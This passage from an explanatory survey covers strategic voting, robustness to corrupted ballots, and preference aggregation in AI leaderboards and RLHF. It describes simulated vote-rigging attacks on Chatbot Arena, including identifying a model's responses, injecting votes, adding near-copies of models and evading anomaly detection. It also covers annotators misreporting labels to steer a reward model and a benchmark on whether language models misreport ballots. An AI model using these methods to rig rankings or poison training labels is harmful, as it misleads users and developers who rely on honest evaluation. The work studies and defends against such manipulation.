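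When plurality does let a voter gain by misreporting, a ballot that works is easier to find than under Borda. In the elections generated by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, a random ballot from the voter who could gain succeeded 27% of the time under plurality, about twice as often as under Borda. Plurality voters usually only need to notice that their favourite can't win, while Borda voters have to arrange the whole ballot.

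Coarse ballots work best when people's preferences are equally coarse. If everyone sees each alternative as either good or bad, approval voting is strategyproof. Goel and colleagues compare their result for budgets to this one. But the nine participants distinguish more than two levels of quality, so with an approval ballot, A's supporters must decide whether B is good enough to approve.

### How often do voters do it?

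The lecture notes illustrate strategic voting with a case from the Roman Senate, using illustrative numbers for 303 voters. 102 voters rank three proposals *a*, *b*, *c*, 101 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, and 100 rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Pliny demanded a plurality vote, which *a* would have won if everyone had voted sincerely. The supporters of *c* voted instead for *b*, which they preferred to *a*, and *b* won.

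Researchers can't measure how common strategic voting is from ballots alone, because a strategic vote for C looks the same as a sincere one. They also have to find out what voters really prefer. Even then, the share of people who misreport understates how many would be willing to. Under plurality, only two of the nine participants have a reason to lie, so 78% of the ballots would be honest even if all nine were fully strategic.

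Leung and colleagues suggest that misreporting may be rare in large elections because real rules resemble theirs, but this is a conjecture from theory, not a finding from voting data. Students in the Zurich budgeting experiment said they cared little about a project's chances of winning. However, people may not always admit to voting tactically, and students spending imaginary money may not behave like voters in a contested election.

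The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues is meant to test whether language models vote strategically. It contains 300 elections in which misreporting can help and 300 in which it can't. The model receives a preference ranking, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots. It also receives one of four versions of the instructions: to vote honestly, to get the best result it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert. A computer tries every possible ballot to check whether the model's choice was the best available.

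The paper reports no results for any language model, only baselines. Voting honestly never produces a useful lie, and voting at random produces one in 22% of the elections where one exists. When lying can't help, a random ballot still differs from the honest one 93% of the time. A model that often votes dishonestly could therefore just be making mistakes. Success would show only that a model can find a useful lie when it sees every other ballot, which human voters rarely do.

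### How much harm does it do?

Misreporting can improve the result. When B's supporters switch to C under plurality, the total rating rises from 40 to 48. When A's supporters exaggerate how much they like B under rating sums, the total falls from 48 to 27. But B beats both rivals head to head, so someone who thinks the majority's choice should win would welcome B's win.

Researchers measure the damage more generally by letting voters start from honest ballots and change them one at a time until nobody can gain by changing again. They then take the ratio of the final and original winners' scores on the honest ballots. According to the lecture notes, Brânzei and colleagues found a ratio close to 1 for plurality and a much worse one for Borda. A single plurality voter can change the winner only if another alternative is almost level with the leader, so the first such change can reduce the winner's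 number of genuine first places only slightly.

In the three-person Borda example, Y leads X by 7 points to 6 after the third person puts X last. If one of X's two supporters responds by putting Y last, X wins again. But if both do, X and Z tie for first place with 6 points each, although all three people prefer both X and Y to Z.

These ratios use each rule's own scores, so they don't measure welfare. The results also cover only outcomes that voters can reach from honest ballots. Conitzer and Walsh warn that a popular alternative can lose simply because everyone expects it to, so nobody has a reason to vote for it.

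They also point out that misreporting causes problems even when the right alternative wins. People spend effort working out how to vote, and those who know less about the others' plans vote less effectively. The ballots also become less informative about what people prefer. After B's supporters switch to C, B gets no votes in the plurality count, and an organiser might leave B off the next ballot even though it would beat either rival head to head.

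## How many dishonest or fake participants can a rule withstand?

People who misreport to get a result they prefer will cast only ballots that help them, but a vandal, an intruder in the database or someone with a thousand fake accounts might submit anything. To cover all these cases, researchers let a certain share of the answers, the corrupted share, take any value and work out how far the result can move.

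### One wild answer

Suppose the five numbers from the earlier median example, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, are annual fees in euros that club members propose. If the member who proposed €90 enters €9,000,000 instead, the mean rises from €38 to about €1.8 million, but the median stays at €30. The median is still €30 if the member who wants €40 does the same. It takes three corrupted reports to make the median arbitrarily large.

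The breakdown point is the smallest share of reports that must be corrupted to move a result without limit. It is 1/*n* for the mean of *n* reports, which is close to zero in a large group, and about one half for the median.

A result can still move a long way before it breaks down. If a tenth of all reports are fake, the median stays between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest reports. That range is narrow if most people want similar things. But if 46 honest members want a fee of €0 and 44 want €100, ten fake reports of €100 move the median from €0 to €100.

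The breakdown point is of little use for ordinary elections, because no ballot can have an unlimited effect. The number of ballots needed to change the result depends instead on the margin. If 10,000 people split 51% to 49% between two alternatives, an intruder can reverse the result by altering 101 ballots or adding 201 fake ones. Adding takes about twice as many because an altered ballot takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A more sophisticated rule wouldn't prevent this, because an honest electorate that narrowly preferred the other alternative could have cast exactly the same ballots.

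A person can also use fake participants to manipulate rules that are safe from misreporting. The median is strategyproof when each person has one report. But if the member who wants a €40 fee registers two fake members who each propose €100, the median of the seven reports is €40. Computer scientists call taking part under many identities a Sybil attack.

### Colluding voters and long rankings

A ranking of hundreds of alternatives gives a colluding group many positions to manipulate. In *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, Liu and Moitra (2021) start from the Mallows model and warn that a single outlying ballot can usually badly corrupt a maximum likelihood estimate, such as the Kemeny ranking. This seems too strong when voters are fairly accurate, because one ballot adds only one vote to the comparison of each pair. Liu and Moitra note that in that case, majority votes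 on each pair recover the true order even if a small share of ballots is corrupted.

Dishonest voters are hard to withstand when honest ballots are nearly random. With *φ* = 0.99, honest voters put two neighbouring alternatives in the right order only 50.25% of the time. If 1% of voters collude and submit the exact reverse of the true ranking, they reverse the majority on every neighbouring pair, so a longer ranking has more reversed pairs.

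In Liu and Moitra's model, all honest rankings are independent draws from one Mallows model. An attacker with unlimited computing power sees all of them and replaces up to a share *ε* with any rankings it chooses. No method can always recover the true ranking exactly, because two similar true rankings produce similar sets of ballots, and the attacker can make one set look like the other. Liu and Moitra therefore aim for a ranking close to the true one. They measure the error by squaring the number of places by which each alternative is off, adding the squares and taking the square root. Swapping two neighbours gives an error of about 1.4.

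Their algorithm treats each ballot as a list of positions, estimates each alternative's average position, and sorts the alternatives by these averages. With ordinary averages, the colluders could move alternatives up or down the ranking. But a small group can shift an average noticeably only by casting ballots that are far from the rest in the same direction, which spreads the ballots out more in that direction than honest voting would. Methods from robust statistics look for this extra spread and reduce the influence of the ballots that cause it.

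Recognising extra spread requires an estimate of how spread out honest ballots would be, but this depends on the true ranking, which is what the algorithm is meant to find. The algorithm therefore starts with a rough ranking. For each alternative on each ballot, it makes two counts: how many alternatives above that one in the rough ranking are below it on the ballot, and how many below it in the rough ranking are above it on the ballot. If the rough ranking were correct, the first counts would be independent across alternatives, and so would the second, which would make the honest spread easy to calculate. With a nearly correct ranking, the calculation is nearly right and leads to a better ranking. The algorithm repeats this process, and each round cuts the error by a constant factor.

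If the corrupted share is below 0.1, the final error is at most proportional to

*ε* log(1/*ε*) / (1 − *φ*).

The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, so a longer ranking gives the colluders no extra power. No method can improve on it by more than the logarithmic factor. Earlier work by Mossel and colleagues covered coalitions of at most about √*n* among *n* voters, or 1,000 in a million, whereas this guarantee allows for nearly 100,000. However, they assumed less about honest voters and studied a different question, how likely a coalition is to change the winner.

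The guarantee requires a strong assumption and many ballots. The number of ballots must grow roughly as (*n*/*ε*)², where *n* is the number of alternatives and *ε* is the corrupted share. With 20 alternatives and a corrupted share of 5%, this is 160,000 ballots, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers the ranking as a whole, so colluders might still be able to swap the top two alternatives.

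The assumption that honest voters all make random errors around the same true ranking is harder to accept, because it excludes an electorate with two sincere camps. If 8% of voters honestly held an unusual view, their ballots could look just like those of an 8% coalition, and the algorithm would discount them in the same way.

### Buying places on an AI leaderboard

The effect of fake votes is easiest to measure on public leaderboards that rank AI models. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. Anyone can vote, and developers advertise high ranks.

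Models have recognisable styles, so hiding their names may not stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, found that software could recognise a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes.

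Without countermeasures, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the ranking. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, about 0.2% of the total. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked one rose four places with 381 votes. But the simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared, which was rare, so casting the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, enough for a site to notice.

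*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs far fewer prompts. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all scores together, so a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third. Also using about 1.7 million past votes, the study found that hundreds of added votes could raise a model's rank. This count includes every pair the attacker sees, so it should be compared with the other study's tens of thousands of prompts rather than its thousand votes.

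Adding 20,000 dishonest votes, about 1.2% of the total, raised a model by about ten places on average when the attacker always knew which models it was seeing. The gain fell to between four and six places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the pairs. Adding 100,000 votes from other people lowered the model by only about one place.

All these results come from simulations. In early 2025, the site's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

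A later test suggests that the counting method is still vulnerable. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used just over 100,000 public votes on 55 models. For a fairly large group of models, less than 2% of the votes was enough to raise a model by two or three places. With up to 10%, some models rose by as many as 20 places. This test also used stored data, so it doesn't show how many of those votes the live site would have blocked.

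Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the problem to the Borda rule. Bradley–Terry scores implicitly rank models as Borda does, by how likely people are to prefer each one to the others. Adding alternatives can therefore change the order of the existing ones. In the earlier example with nine participants, B wins under Borda with 11 points to 8 each for A and C. If someone enters two copies of C and every participant ranks them immediately below the original, C wins with 26 points to B's 23, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

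On the leaderboard data, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model by up to 15 places, although a rise of one to seven places was more typical. Checking voters' identities doesn't prevent this, because the fakes are among the models being ranked, not the voters.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A leaderboard can also be fragile when no one is attacking it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

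| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-placed version had lost the two removed votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these losses, it moved into first place.

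More votes make each model's score more precise, but they don't widen the gap between the models. If a million people compare two models and 500,001 prefer X, removing three of X's votes puts Y ahead. If 100 people vote and 70 prefer X, putting Y ahead requires removing 41 of X's votes.

The Bradley–Terry model also gives surprising results more weight. A vote's effect on the scores is roughly proportional to the difference between the actual outcome and its predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a comparison, that difference is 0.05 for a win and 0.95 for a loss. One upset therefore counts about as much as 19 expected wins, which is how two votes out of 57,477 can matter so much.

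The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as saying we can't assume such a leader will consistently outperform the other models in practice. This seems right, but it doesn't mean the leaderboard is likely to be badly wrong. The study searched all the votes for those whose removal would most affect the ranking. Deleting two votes at random would remove this particular pair about once in 1.65 billion attempts, although other pairs might also change the leader. And if the top two models are almost equally good, users lose little when the models swap places.

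Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses carefully designed questions and expert annotators. But it also has only six models, so its top model may have had a larger lead.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on the same 57,477 votes. They changed the leader by deleting five votes or reversing three. Such searches are approximate and can miss a smaller set, as this one did. On MT-bench, 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 deletions, because reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

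### What defences cost honest participants

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* compares defences by how much they raise the attacker's costs. If an attack takes *N* actions and the site allows *m* per account, the total cost is

⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × (cost of an account) + *N* × (cost of an action) + (cost of learning to recognise the model).

Without countermeasures, an attacker needs only one account and spends almost nothing on actions, so the main cost is about $440 for learning to recognise the model. Defences raise the cost of accounts and actions, but often for honest participants as well.

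Requiring a login makes fake accounts harder to create. It is little trouble for most honest users, who already have an email address or phone number, but some may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. Identity checks can do more harm in a public vote, where a resident without the right document might be unable to vote. They also can't stop a rich attacker from paying real people to vote.

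Limits on each person's influence work only if extra identities are hard to get. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, the attack that took 206,000 prompts would need 4,120 accounts. The study suggests that a site could set the limit at the median number of prompts that honest users send. Close to half of honest users would then reach it. The limit would also make the votes more representative of the site's users, because a few very active people would have less influence.

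A site can also make every action take more effort, for example by asking users to solve a puzzle before each vote, but honest users have to solve it too. Rejecting prompts that someone has already used would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, but it would also discard the votes of people who ask a common question.

Anomaly detection looks for accounts that vote unlike ordinary users. The version in the study flags an account if an honest user would have less than a 1% chance of producing such an unusual record, so it will also flag about one honest user in a hundred. It catches careless attackers, but an attacker who mostly agrees with the public ranking can avoid it. The site could show users a slightly altered ranking to expose anyone who copies it, but honest users would then see the wrong order too.

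Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards individual votes instead of whole accounts. In its strictest form, it ignores any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on current scores. With this filter, the most effective attacks raised a model six or seven places instead of nine or ten. The filter would also discard honest votes that disagree with the ranking, and make it harder for an underrated model to rise. It would probably have removed the two upset votes on Chatbot Arena whose removal alone changes the leader.

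Robust estimators have a similar drawback, because they discount sincere minorities along with colluders. Liu and Moitra's method also doesn't apply directly to these leaderboards, where people compare two models at a time instead of ranking them all. Liu and Moitra leave efficient robust methods for other statistical models of rankings as an open question.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users before the researchers began working with its developers. By January 2025 it was adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) says it publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and logs changes to its method, so that outsiders can check the results. Under a policy that Arena (2026) updated in April 2026, the site guards against dishonest developers by removing a model if its public version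 differs from the one people voted on before its release.

A site can show how uncertain its rankings are without asking voters to do anything extra. It can give each score a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and call two models tied if their intervals overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that making a lower-ranked model overtake a higher one with no overlap took 13 times as many changes on average as just reversing their order, but in several datasets this was still less than 5% of the votes. Turning a clear lead into a tie can be easier. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the leader was no longer alone at the top after a small share of votes was removed.

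Confidence intervals account only for random error, though. Fake votes count as extra data, so an attack can raise a model's rank and narrow its interval at the same time.

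## What does a reward model do with conflicting preferences?

AI developers also use Bradley–Terry scores to train new models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method has four steps:

1. A developer takes a base model that can already answer prompts and collects several responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators see two responses at a time and pick the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts how often annotators prefer one to the other.
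4. The developer trains the base model to produce high-scoring responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour.

If the base model gives response *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the reward model scores it *r*(*y*), the best trade-off in the last step gives *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/*λ*),

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With *λ* = 1, the probability of the higher-scoring one rises to 52%. With *λ* = 0.02, it rises to 99%. A small error in the rewards can therefore have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

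Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. If annotators really want different things, fitting the model still produces one score per response, so it acts as an aggregation rule.

### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose annotators compare responses to a single prompt. Both responses in each pair come independently from the same pool, in which response *z* has a share *q*(*z*). Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*, and count a response compared with itself as half a win. Suppose also that the developer has unlimited data and can give each response any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing the scores that minimise

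−Σ *q*(*y*) *q*(*z*) *P*(*y*, *z*) log *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), with *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The slope of this expression with respect to *r*(*y*) is

*q*(*y*) Σ *q*(*z*) [*σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y*, *z*)],

where the sum now runs over *z*. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

Σ *q*(*z*) *P*(*y*, *z*) = Σ *q*(*z*) *σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The left side is the chance that *y* beats a random response from the pool, which is *y*'s Borda score weighted by how often each response serves as a comparison. The right side is an increasing function of *r*(*y*), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore always gets a higher reward.

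The proof holds even if annotators disagree or the Bradley–Terry model describes them poorly. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, which assumed that the model was correct.

Seven of the nine participants rate B at only 1 out of 10, yet the reward model gives B the highest score. Borda favours responses that do fairly well in most comparisons, so a bland answer can beat one that some people love and others dislike.

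### Near-copies of a response

The weights matter because a language model often produces the same answer in many slightly different wordings. The table compares a pool with one copy of each alternative to pools that also contain a near-copy of A or B. Annotators treat the near-copy exactly like the original. The percentages are weighted Borda scores.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 46.3% | 57.4% | 46.3% |
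| A, B, C and a near-copy of B | 45.8% | 55.6% | 43.1% |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of A | 47.2% | 56.9% | 48.6% |

A and C tie when A, B and C are equally common. In general, A's score minus C's is (3*q*(B) − 1)/18, where *q*(B) is the combined share of B and its near-copies. A therefore scores higher than C when that share exceeds a third, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding near-copies of B helps A because A wins four of nine votes against B, while C wins only three. C beats A head to head, so adding a near-copy of A puts C ahead.

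Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to find. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each response by its uniqueness. They place responses in a space where similar ones are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the pool. Near-copies therefore split one region, and adding one more barely changes the rewards.

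Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.1, B at 0.5 and C at 0.9. Their weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If a near-copy of B is added at 0.52, B and the copy have a combined weight of 0.41, up from 0.4 for B alone. Without the remedy, their combined share would be a half, up from a third for B alone.

The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity, and the choice can change the ranking. With the positions above, B's weight is more than a third, so A ranks ahead of C. If another measure puts A at 0.2 and C at 0.8, B's weight is 0.3 and C ranks ahead of A. The guarantee also requires similar responses to win similar shares of votes. A measure that places "take this with food" next to "don't take this with food" wouldn't meet this requirement.

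### Majority labels and shared features

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every *P*(*y*, *z*) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's score depends on how many others it beats. If all pairs are sampled equally often, this ranks the responses by Copeland's rule.

Among the nine participants, B beats both rivals and C beats A by 5 votes to 4, so the order becomes B, C, A. Near-copies of B no longer affect the order of A and C. But a 5–4 majority now counts as much as a unanimous one, so the reward model can't learn that the group is almost evenly divided between A and C. Because the labels are one-sided, the fitted scores can also grow without limit unless the developer penalises large ones.

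So far, the reward model could give each response any score. A real reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features that many responses share. This can make it violate unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. Borda meets this requirement, and so does a reward model that can give each response any score.

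Suppose a reward model adds up a weight times a response's detail and a weight times its accuracy. Five annotators compare these responses:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 10 |
| X | 0 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 9 |

Three annotators always prefer the more detailed response, and two always prefer the less detailed one. When two responses are equally detailed, all five prefer the more accurate one. Everyone therefore prefers W to X. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives

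reward = 0.048 × detail − 0.019 × accuracy,

so X scores higher than W.

The annotators split 3 to 2 whenever detail differs, whether by 1 point or by 10. A score based on detail alone can't match this, because its reward gap is ten times as large for a 10-point difference as for a 1-point difference. The fit compensates by raising Y's reward, which it can only do by rewarding low accuracy. The resulting error on W and X is small, because their accuracy differs by just one point.

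A positive weight on accuracy would have ranked W above X, and each annotator's own preferences fit a formula of this kind. Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur under a broad class of fitting methods, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more complex reward models, according to Halpern and colleagues. These proofs don't show that such failures are common. In practice, developers often train the features as well, and annotators are rarely unanimous.

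### How much usefulness is lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply distortion to these training methods. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers *x* to *y* with probability *σ*(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). A larger *β* means choices follow utilities more closely. As an illustration, they suggest that users might pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, which gives *β* ≈ 4.6.

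Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 19% of users value response X at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81% value X at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With *β* = 4.6, the first group picks X 99% of the time and the second group picks it 39% of the time, so X wins about half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. The data look random, but X provides about 2.3 times as much average utility as any other response. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second's but shifts its choices only about four times as far from 50%, so comparisons underrepresent strong preferences.

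In general, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) · (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

when there are many responses. For *β* ≈ 4.6, this is about 2.34.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It finds a way of responding that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other, rather than fitting scores. Without a penalty, this is a maximal lottery, which Shah's voting rule also builds on. If one response beats all others, Nash learning always gives that response. If responses beat each other in a cycle, it mixes several of them.

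The proof replaces the curve *σ* with straight lines. For any two utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

*σ*(*β*(*u* − *v*)) − 1/2 ≤ *β*(*u*/4 − *ℓv*), with *ℓ* = (*σ*(*β*) − 1/2)/*β*.

Let *u* be a user's utility from the Nash policy's response and *v* their utility from the best policy's response. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4*ℓ*) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the bound above.

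The table compares the worst-case results for *β* ≈ 4.6.

| Method | No penalty | With a penalty for leaving the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with *β* |

With a penalty, each method is compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the base model. Without a penalty, RLHF always gives the Borda winner, and for large *β* its worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's. Even with this guarantee, Nash learning isn't better in every case. For the nine participants, both methods always give B, which has the lowest total rating.

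### When the comparisons don't match the base model

RLHF does much worse with a penalty because the reward model may learn mainly from responses the base model hardly ever gives. Suppose near-copies of B make up half of the comparison pool for the nine participants, so A has a slightly higher reward than C. The base model gives A and C equally often, and B only once in a million responses. With *λ* = 0.05, training raises A's share to about 90%. B has the highest reward but stays below 1% because it starts out so rare. The average total rating falls from 44 to about 41, whereas always giving C would raise it to 48.

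Gölz and colleagues construct a more extreme case. With *β* = 4.6, it could look like this:

| Users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose 99% of the responses in the comparison pool are Z. The reward model then learns about X and Y almost entirely from their comparisons with Z. X beats Z 4.6% of the time, and Y beats Z 4.9% of the time because a few people like Y a lot, so Y gets the higher reward. If the base model gives X and Y equally often and almost never gives Z, training moves it towards Y, even though X provides about five times as much average utility.

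With *β* = 10, the ratio in this kind of example can reach about 640, while Nash learning guarantees at most about 5. At that *β*, users would pick the worst possible response over the best only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so such a large loss requires very consistent choices. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They warn that this could affect public leaderboards, which fit the same model and show new and highly ranked AI models more often.

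Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They show that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison pool and the base model, not from RLHF itself. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to *βB*, where *B* limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's share of the pool and its probability under the base model. A 1,000-fold mismatch gives *B* ≈ 7, and a million-fold mismatch gives *B* ≈ 14. If the two match, the distortion is at most proportional to *β*, the same growth rate as for Nash learning.

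This answers a question the earlier paper left open and is consistent with the earlier examples, which all rely on a mismatch. The practical advice for developers is to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, because reusing comparisons of another model's responses gives a weaker guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

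The case for RLHF is still weaker than the case for Nash learning. Two methods with the same growth rate can still differ by a constant factor, and without a penalty that factor is at least about two for large *β*. Oko and colleagues also analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, while the earlier paper doesn't clip them. Gölz and colleagues analyse each prompt separately, so they leave out errors that arise when a reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

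### Who bears the loss?

Some users can lose a lot even when the average is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that lets a system respond differently to different groups, such as age groups. The method achieves the same worst-case bound as Nash learning for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per user.

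They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured each group's distortion relative to the best single mix of coffees for that group. The table gives the average distortion for whichever of six groups did worst.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |
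| Equal chances for all four coffees | 1.12 |
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but made several groups worse off than an even mix would have. All these losses are well below the theoretical worst cases, partly because every method had to stay fairly close to the even mix. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at a tenth of the data, and included groups whose tastes differed from the average. The test therefore shows that the method can help, but not how much it would help groups chosen another way.

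Giving each of the nine participants their own favourite response would raise the total rating from 48 to 90. That works for private advice but not for a decision that applies to everyone. Halpern and colleagues also note that personalised responses could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### Asking annotators for more

Another option is to collect more information from each annotator. In the example where 19% of users love X, every comparison splits evenly, so one answer per person can't show that users are divided over X. Asking each person to compare X with two different responses can. If everyone were indifferent, 25% would choose X both times, but here 31% do, because the people who love X nearly always choose it.

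Two comparisons per annotator don't show whether the minority loves X or hates it. If 19% of annotators valued X at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest valued X at 0.1 and everything else at 0, 30% would choose X both times, almost the same share as when the minority loves X. A third comparison would separate the two cases, since 23% would choose X all three times if the minority loves X and 19% if it hates X. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the full mix of preferences, but only under extra assumptions, such as that people's utilities depend on known features of the responses.

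A developer who knew the mix of preferences could aim for something other than the highest average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are the same, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first. A single comparison per person doesn't give the developer enough information to make that choice.

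Annotators could also pick the best of three responses, which can distinguish patterns of preference that look the same in pairwise comparisons. Suppose X and Y are similar and half the users like both, while the other half like Z. Every pair splits evenly. The same happens if each response is the favourite of a third of users, who are indifferent between the other two. When annotators choose among all three, Z gets half of the choices in the first case and a third in the second. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three questions reveal essentially everything about such patterns.

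Response times are easier to collect, because a website can record them without asking extra questions. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference. In the kidney studies, people were slower to give answers that were unusual for them, which fits this idea. But people also take longer when the responses are long, and some read more slowly than others, so a developer would have to separate these effects from hesitation before using speed to measure how strong a preference is.

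## How far can misreported or corrupted labels move a trained model?

The reward models described so far learn from annotators who choose the responses they prefer. But an annotator who wants to steer the model may do so more effectively by misreporting their preferences, and an outsider may add or change labels in a dataset that many developers use.

### One annotator against nine

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport to influence the trained model. Each response has known features, such as its accuracy or length, and an annotator's reward from it is a weighted sum of these features. Honest annotators choose between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their true weights. A strategic annotator can choose as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximize the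 annotators' average reward under their true weights.

One annotator can ruin the result by overstating a feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version of their example with ten annotators and two responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Formality | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose response X scores 10 points for accuracy and 0 for formality, while response Y scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for formality and 10 for bullet points. Nine annotators value only accuracy, at 1 per point, and a tenth values only formality, also at 1 per point. If all ten label honestly, a developer who estimates each person's rewards and adds them up gets 90 for X and 1 for Y. If the tenth instead labels as if they valued only bullet points, at 10 per point, Y's estimated total rises to 100, so the developer trains the model to give Y. The true total falls from 90 to 1, and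 the tenth annotator gains 1.

An annotator can exaggerate their preferences just by choosing very consistently, because a Bradley–Terry fit turns consistent choices into large weights. An annotator with a weight of 1 picks the response with one more point 73% of the time, while one with a weight of 10 picks it 99.995% of the time.

The trick works here because the nine others' preferences are weak relative to the largest weight the developer accepts. If weights were capped at 5, Y would reach only 50 and X would win. But the cap would also understate the preferences of anyone who really does feel more strongly than that.

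Annotators can still gain by misreporting when a developer protects the worst-off annotator by picking the response with the highest minimum reward. Suppose response X gives two annotators a reward of 0.5 each, while response Y gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375. The developer picks X if both label honestly, but the first annotator can get Y by labelling as if X were worthless to them.

### What strategyproofness costs

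Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof training method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. With ten annotators, the limit is 10%. More labels don't raise this limit, because it comes from annotators' incentives, not from errors in estimating their preferences.

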